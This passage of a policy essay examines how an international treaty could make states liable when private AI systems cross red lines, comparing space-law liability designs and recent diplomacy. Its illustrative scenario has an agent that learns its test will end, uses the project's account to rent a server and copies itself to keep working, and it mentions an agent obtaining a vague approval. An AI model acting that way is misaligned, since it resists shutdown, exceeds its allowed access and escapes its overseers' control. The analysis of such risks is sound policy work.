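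The government plans to introduce its bill in 2027. A parliamentary committee has since published 46 recommendations, but *Australia's AI Inquiry* (Piper Alderman, 2026) points out that these do not change the law either. A fine under the new offence would go to the Australian treasury. That would be some help to a government agency, but a private hospital with the same forensic costs would still have to sue to recover them.

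## What a state liability rule for AI red lines would have to say

The Liability Convention makes a state pay for damage that a lawful activity causes, whereas a red line forbids conduct whether or not it causes damage. In the Medicare breach, the agent did something forbidden but damaged almost nothing, so the breach would have had no legal consequence under a treaty that copied the Convention.

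The gap is widest for self-replication. Suppose a company in state A tests an agent on a long programming task. The agent learns that the test will end at midnight, so it uses the project's account to rent a server from a cloud company in state B and copies itself there. The copy only continues the task, and after nine days an engineer notices the invoice and deletes the copy. The cloud company has been paid and nobody in B has lost anything, so A would owe nothing under the Convention. But a clause modelled on Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, read in the traditional way, would put A in breach as soon as the copy started running.

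States could also narrow the gap by writing damage into the red line itself. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which leading scientists agreed on in Beijing, does this for hacking. It forbids systems that can autonomously carry out cyberattacks "resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm", wording that would probably not cover the Medicare breach. Its red line on self-replication doesn't mention damage and requires only that no system be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance".

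That difference makes sense. A treaty would forbid self-copying because a copy outside its developer's control might do harm later, when nobody can stop it. A prohibition that applied only after the harm would come too late. An AI treaty therefore needs a consequence for crossing a red line even if the crossing has caused no harm, and a compensation rule cannot provide one.

### Four designs

A treaty could make the home state answer for private crossings in at least four ways.

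| Design | Trigger | Who pays | What the claimant must prove | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach clause | A private crossing | Home state | The crossing, and whose company ran the system | An end to the crossing and assurances; money if there was damage |
| Absolute liability | Damage from a crossing | Home state, with recourse against the company | The crossing, causation and loss | Money |
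| Developer liability | Damage from a crossing | Developer and its insurer, then the home state | The same, plus the developer's failure to pay | Money |
| Due diligence | The home state's failure to take reasonable measures | Home state, if it was careless | What the government should have done | Better regulation; money if the failure led to damage |

To compare them, also imagine a worse version of the case, in which the copy moves from the rented server into a hospital's network in B and corrupts the patient records. The hospital loses $40 million, but the company has $25 million in assets and insurance.

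Under a breach clause, A is responsible for both versions. It must make sure that the harmless copy is gone, and B can ask for assurances, such as a rule that no agent may open a paid account without an engineer's signature. If the treaty protects an interest that all its parties share, the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility let any of them make these demands, even if the copy never reached their territory. A owes no money for the harmless copy because it caused no loss, but it owes the full $40 million for the hospital.

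General international law would not produce this result because it seldom holds states responsible for private conduct, as *Artificial Intelligence in Outer Space* explains. The treaty would need an express clause, and repeating Article VI's wording would not be enough. Article VI covers the activities of "non-governmental entities", and an AI agent is not one, so State A could argue that its company copied nothing and that the agent acted alone.

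*Treaty-Following AI*, an article about agents designed to refuse any action that would violate a chosen treaty, proposes that an agent's actions should count as those of the state that deploys it. But it leaves out agents that private companies deploy. For those, the clause would have to treat the agent's actions as the company's, and the company's actions as those of its home state. The American bill summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *strict liability model bill one pager* (2026) offers a template for attributing the agent's actions to the company. Under that bill, it is never a defence that a model "acted on its own".

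"Approval" needs a definition too. If the agent had asked permission to "extend the working environment" and a tired engineer had clicked yes, A could say that a human had approved the copy. The treaty should probably require the approver to know that the system will copy itself and to have authority over the system, because otherwise a thief who steals a model could approve its copies.

The main drawback of a breach clause is that it exposes the home state to countermeasures. An injured state may suspend some of its own obligations towards the state in breach, in proportion to the injury. That is a harsh result if the company and the regulator were both careful and the copy did nothing. Governments would be more likely to accept the clause if it ruled out countermeasures whenever the home state had reported the crossing and ended it within a few days.

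Absolute liability does not cover the harmless copy. A pays $40 million for the hospital and recovers $25 million from the company, so A's taxpayers lose $15 million. Even in the hospital case, A could dispute whether corrupted records are damaged property under the 1972 definition of damage. An AI treaty would have to list as damage the loss of data, the loss of use of a computer system and the reasonable cost of examining it after an intrusion. The last item would let the cloud company in B at least claim the cost of checking its server.

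Under developer liability, the company and its insurer pay $25 million and A pays the remaining $15 million. Everyone ends up with the same amount as under absolute liability, provided that A would have used its recourse in full. Unlike under absolute liability, the hospital can claim without its government's help, but it may have to sue abroad and then wait for a bankruptcy court before A pays anything. The treaty could shorten the wait by setting a deadline after which A must pay, as the Liability Convention does for the members of an international organisation.

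The Future of Life Institute's bill would be a good starting point for the developer's share, but it is too narrow for this case. It applies to companies that train or control models built with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it makes them strictly liable only for catastrophic harm, which might not include harm involving one hospital's records.

Under a due diligence standard, A's liability in both versions depends on what its government did. If A had no rule about self-copying, or had one but never checked the laboratory, it was in breach before the agent rented the server. If A had sensible rules and enforced them, it owes nothing in either version. The hospital could then sue the company for at most $25 million.

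*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that states already have a duty to regulate AI. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden derive this duty from the human right to life and from the precautionary principle, which holds that states should not wait for scientific certainty before acting against a potentially serious harm. They admit that lawyers still debate the principle's exact content. Their concern is human extinction, so the duty they describe would cover self-replication mainly as a step towards it. Even if they are right, a hospital would gain little from a duty to regulate unless it could show which regulation was missing and that its absence caused the hospital's loss.

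The breach clause is the only rule that applies to every harmless copy. Absolute liability and developer liability are the only rules that compensate the hospital without an argument about whether anyone broke a duty of care or which remedies a breach allows. A sensible treaty would combine a breach clause that has mild remedies with one of these two compensation rules. The Outer Space Treaty works roughly this way, with Article VI for breaches and Article VII for damage. The final bill is the same under either compensation rule, so the choice between them matters less than it seems.

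### Whether a developer would take a precaution

A liability rule may also prevent some crossings if it makes precautions worth their cost to the developer. In an invented example, a developer can spend $1 million on a monitoring system that cuts the chance of a $100 million harm from 4% to 1%. The expected harm falls from $4 million to $1 million, a saving of $3 million, so the system is clearly worth buying from society's point of view.

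The developer saves less than that, because it pays only if someone traces the harm to its system, the home state pays the claim and the state then recovers the money. Its expected saving is

$3 million × d × s × r,

where *d* is the chance of tracing the harm, *s* is the share of the loss that the home state pays, and *r* is the share of that payment that the state recovers from the developer.

| Tracing (d) | Share paid (s) | Share recovered (r) | Developer's saving | Does it spend $1 million? |
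|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | $0.75 million | No |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 | $1.35 million | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.15 | $0.20 million | No |
| 1 | 0.21 | 1 | $0.63 million | No |

This precaution is worth buying only if the product of the three numbers exceeds one third. Better tracing changes the developer's decision between the first and second rows, although the amount of compensation stays the same. In the third row, the state recovers only 15%, as France would have after the refinery accident described earlier, and the incentive almost disappears. The last row uses the share of its costs that Canada recovered for Cosmos 954. Settlements that low would not make the precaution worth buying even if tracing were certain.

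The third row still leaves an incentive for precaution, because the government must pay whatever the developer avoids paying. The precaution would save the government about $1.15 million in expected costs, and the government can require the company to spend the $1 million. State liability can therefore work through regulation even when recourse is weak. This depends on a finance ministry noticing a small chance of a distant claim, and finance ministries do not always notice such risks.

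The calculation leaves out costs that a developer bears anyway, such as OpenAI's search of its records after the Medicare breach. It also assumes that somebody knows the 4% and the 1%. Tran argues that nobody can yet put probabilities on the likelihood and severity of AI harms, so a real developer would be guessing. And *s* doesn't apply if a copy harms nobody, so to discourage harmless crossings, the home state would have to fine the company or suspend its licence under national law.

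### Several states behind one agent

Suppose a company in state A trained the model, a software firm in state B ran the agent, the servers were in state C, and the hospital is in state D. A and B are both home states, since A has jurisdiction over the developer and B over the firm running the agent. Each could tell D to claim from the other.

Space law has had this problem since 1967. Pedrazzi notes that on a broad reading of Article VI, several states can be responsible for a single private space activity. An AI treaty could make A and B jointly liable, as the Liability Convention does with joint launchers, so that D could claim its $40 million from either. The treaty should leave C out unless C knew about the crossing and let it continue, because a country that merely hosts a data centre knows even less about what runs there than a country that hosts a launch knows about the satellite.

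Dividing the cost between states A and B is harder. The Convention divides the cost of an orbital collision according to fault, but *Space AI* (2025), a survey of AI in spaceflight, points out that international law does not explain how to judge fault when a model's error or unexpected emergent behaviour causes an accident. If neither side can prove fault, splitting the cost equally is crude but predictable.

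B might be a small country, and its firm might be a start-up with no money. After paying D, B would have to recover $20 million from A, a much more powerful country. The rule would protect B better if it made the developer's home state pay first when the agent ran an unaltered model and the operator followed the developer's instructions.

### Weights that nobody can recall

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. If someone steals the weights, or the developer publishes them, the home state can no longer supervise what the model does. It seems unfair to hold a state liable for a system it cannot switch off.

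Under space law, the launching state is liable for damage its satellite causes on the ground, even if hackers have taken over the satellite. Critics of the rule point out that at sea responsibility follows control, so nobody blames a ship's home country for what pirates do with it. But the people harmed by a satellite usually cannot find the hackers, whereas the launching state allowed the launch and could have insisted on better protection. Once the state has paid, it can pursue the hackers.

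The case for continuing liability is even stronger when an agent copies itself, because losing control of the agent is itself what crosses the red line. If A's liability under the treaty ended when the copy escaped, A would not be liable for the event that the red line forbids.

Theft is more difficult, mainly because thieves can copy a stolen model thousands of times, alter it and run it for decades, whereas a launching state's exposure ends once its satellite has fallen. Nuclear law offers a compromise in the Vienna Convention of 1963, which kept a reactor's operator liable for stolen nuclear material, but only for twenty years after the theft. An AI treaty could use a shorter period because defenders learn to recognise an old model's methods, although the model remains just as capable.

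Publishing a model is a choice, like launching a spacecraft. Suppose a company in state A publishes a model, and a firm in state B removes its safeguards and trains it to break into computers. If the altered model attacks a hospital in state D, B should pay first. If the unaltered model carried out the attack, A should pay. D may be unable to tell which version was used, because it sees only the damage and may never obtain the model file. A could therefore be liable unless it showed that someone else had made the change that enabled the attack.

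That default would weigh most heavily on countries whose companies publish their most capable models. At the Security Council in September 2026, China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, called for promoting open-source ecosystems, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. His government would probably resist the default.

### Moving to a lax state

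A rocket company needs one of the few launch sites, but an AI company can re-register its headquarters in another country and rent computers anywhere. If state A joins the treaty and a neighbour does not, a developer that would rather pay the neighbour's taxes than face A's recourse claims has a reason to leave.

American space law already partly prevents companies from escaping regulation by moving abroad, since Americans need a licence to launch even from another country. A treaty on AI could define a company's home state just as broadly, to include the states where it is incorporated, where its managers work and where it trains its models. A company would then have to move all three to escape the rule, and its engineers might not want to go.

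States can also set conditions for access to their markets. IDAIS proposes that countries should have access to global markets only if an international audit finds that their domestic rules meet the common standard. *Treaty-Following AI* mentions that "middle powers" could admit only AI agents that comply with certain standards. If the treaty's members required every foreign developer to post a $500 million guarantee before selling to their hospitals and banks, a victim could claim against the guarantee even if the developer's home state had never joined the treaty. This would be an insurance requirement rather than state liability.

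Control over computing power may matter more than either. In November 2026 the United States tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, shipments of such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence, unless the company has its headquarters in the United States. An American developer that moved its headquarters abroad might therefore need licences for chips that it can now ship freely. Although the rule doesn't concern liability, it shows that a government that controls the supply of chips can still restrict a company that moves abroad. At present mainly the United States has that control, so this reply depends on American cooperation.

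### Losses too large to pay

Tran argues that catastrophic AI harms would exceed the capacity of any single state. He sorts risks by how complex they are and how quickly people have to respond, using a scheme by the political scientist Louis Pauly. The corrupted hospital records would be a simple case, with one victim, a measurable loss and a response within weeks. An agent that shut down several countries' power grids or payment systems would be a complex case needing a much faster response, and the damage could exceed what even a rich state could pay.

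For such harms, a state may be unable to pay what unlimited liability requires. If A is a small country with an annual budget of $10 billion and its one successful laboratory causes a loss of $200 billion, victims would get little more from unlimited liability than from a cap of a few billion. The treaty might work better if it capped each state's share and added a common fund, with states contributing according to how much advanced AI their companies develop. The oil funds already work roughly like this for tanker spills.

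Victims of a spreading failure would also need help within hours, long before anyone could calculate compensation. Tran points to the EU's Civil Protection Mechanism, which obliges members to send support quickly in an emergency. The Liability Convention only requires states to consider sending help. An AI treaty should probably oblige the home state to make its engineers available at once, since they know the system better than anyone in the victim's country. Canada waited four months for useful details about a Soviet reactor, and a self-copying agent could do far more damage in that time.

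None of this would help after an irreversible catastrophe, but that is no reason to leave the hospital with a loss of $40 million.

### A reason to keep quiet

Absolute liability would make it costly for AI companies to report their own breaches. Suppose the $100 million harm in the earlier example has happened, and the home state will pay half of it and then recover that $50 million from the developer. If the developer thinks there is a 30% chance that investigators will find the harm without its help, it would expect to pay $15 million on average if it stays silent and $50 million if it reports the breach.

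A discount for prompt reporting would have to be combined with either a penalty for concealment or better detection. If the treaty cut the bill by a fifth for a developer that reported within three days, reporting would still cost $40 million. To make silence more expensive than that, the penalty for concealment would have to exceed $83 million on top of the compensation. Better detection would make this penalty unnecessary. If rewards for whistleblowers and compulsory record-keeping raised the chance of discovery to 90%, the expected cost of silence would be $45 million, which is already more than the cost of reporting with the discount.

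Governments that will have to pay for crossings also have reasons to hide them. The best protection is a reporting duty that does not depend on liability. Three speakers asked for something similar at the Security Council in September. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio called for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared reporting mechanism, and that Sam Altman urged accurate and rapid systems for reporting and classifying them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wanted international reporting of serious safety incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

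The reporting threshold would determine whether anyone learned of the harmless copy. The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents, and VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports specialists' views on what might trigger its use. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. By that standard, the copy on the rented server would go unreported. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources. That is closer to a red line because it requires no damage. He added that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents.

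### The United States and China

The countries whose companies lead the industry would pay most of the claims, and neither the United States nor China has offered to do so. The American government opposes even much weaker arrangements. On 23 September 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's senior technology adviser, told the Security Council that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control for superintelligence", using the Trump administration's term for AI. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reports that he said Americans' representatives would regulate on their behalf and that other countries should do the same for their own people.

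Supporters of a liability rule could answer that it needs no global regulator. Each government could regulate its companies strictly, loosely or not at all, and would pay only when they harmed another country. That fits Kratsios's vision of sovereign nations better than an international inspectorate would. But a commission of foreigners would decide how much the United States owed, and the United States would probably be the most frequent defendant, so the argument is unlikely to persuade this administration.

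China sounds more willing. Its foreign minister, Wang Yi, said in October that the two countries should discuss "globally-applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). His ministry has described the UN as the main channel for governing AI. It has also stressed respect for each country's "digital sovereignty", as Lianhe Zaobao's *北京称欢迎更多国家探讨人工智能能力建设合作路径* reported that month. The Chinese government could use that phrase to refuse foreign investigators access to a company's records, and many claims would fail without them. China cited Article VI against the United States over the Starlink satellites in 2021, but invoking the rule against another state is easier than accepting liability itself.

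Besides the incident channel, the two governments have set up a regular dialogue. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said it could cover autonomous agents that nobody can control, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. That is close to the self-replication case. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that "no major military operation" should begin without a human involved.

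This resembles a red line, but it covers armies, whose conduct already counts as the state's own, and does not make either government responsible for what a company does. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough at the summit, and the dispute over chips continued. Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, told a panel that the results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship could bear.

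The history of space law is only mildly encouraging. The United States and the Soviet Union were much more hostile to each other in 1967, and they still accepted responsibility for private companies. But they had almost no private space companies at the time, and each thought the other's satellites might harm it. Governments may come to see the same risk in each other's AI. Bessent complained in November that people were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, and a government with that complaint might one day want a treaty that lets it claim compensation from China.

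For now, other governments could start without them. At the Security Council, Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that protecting the public could not be left to technology companies, and his French counterpart wanted an international framework. Britain plans to put AI at the centre of its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. A treaty between such countries would make few of the leading developers' home states liable, but its members could agree on definitions, require incident reports and demand guarantees from foreign companies that sell to them.

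Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Governments would find it easier to accept liability for crossing a line they already regard as absolute. But compensation would be least adequate for a biological attack. A liability rule would suit an unauthorised copy or a break-in much better, because the damage is usually repairable and its cost measurable, though governments are further from agreeing to prohibit those.
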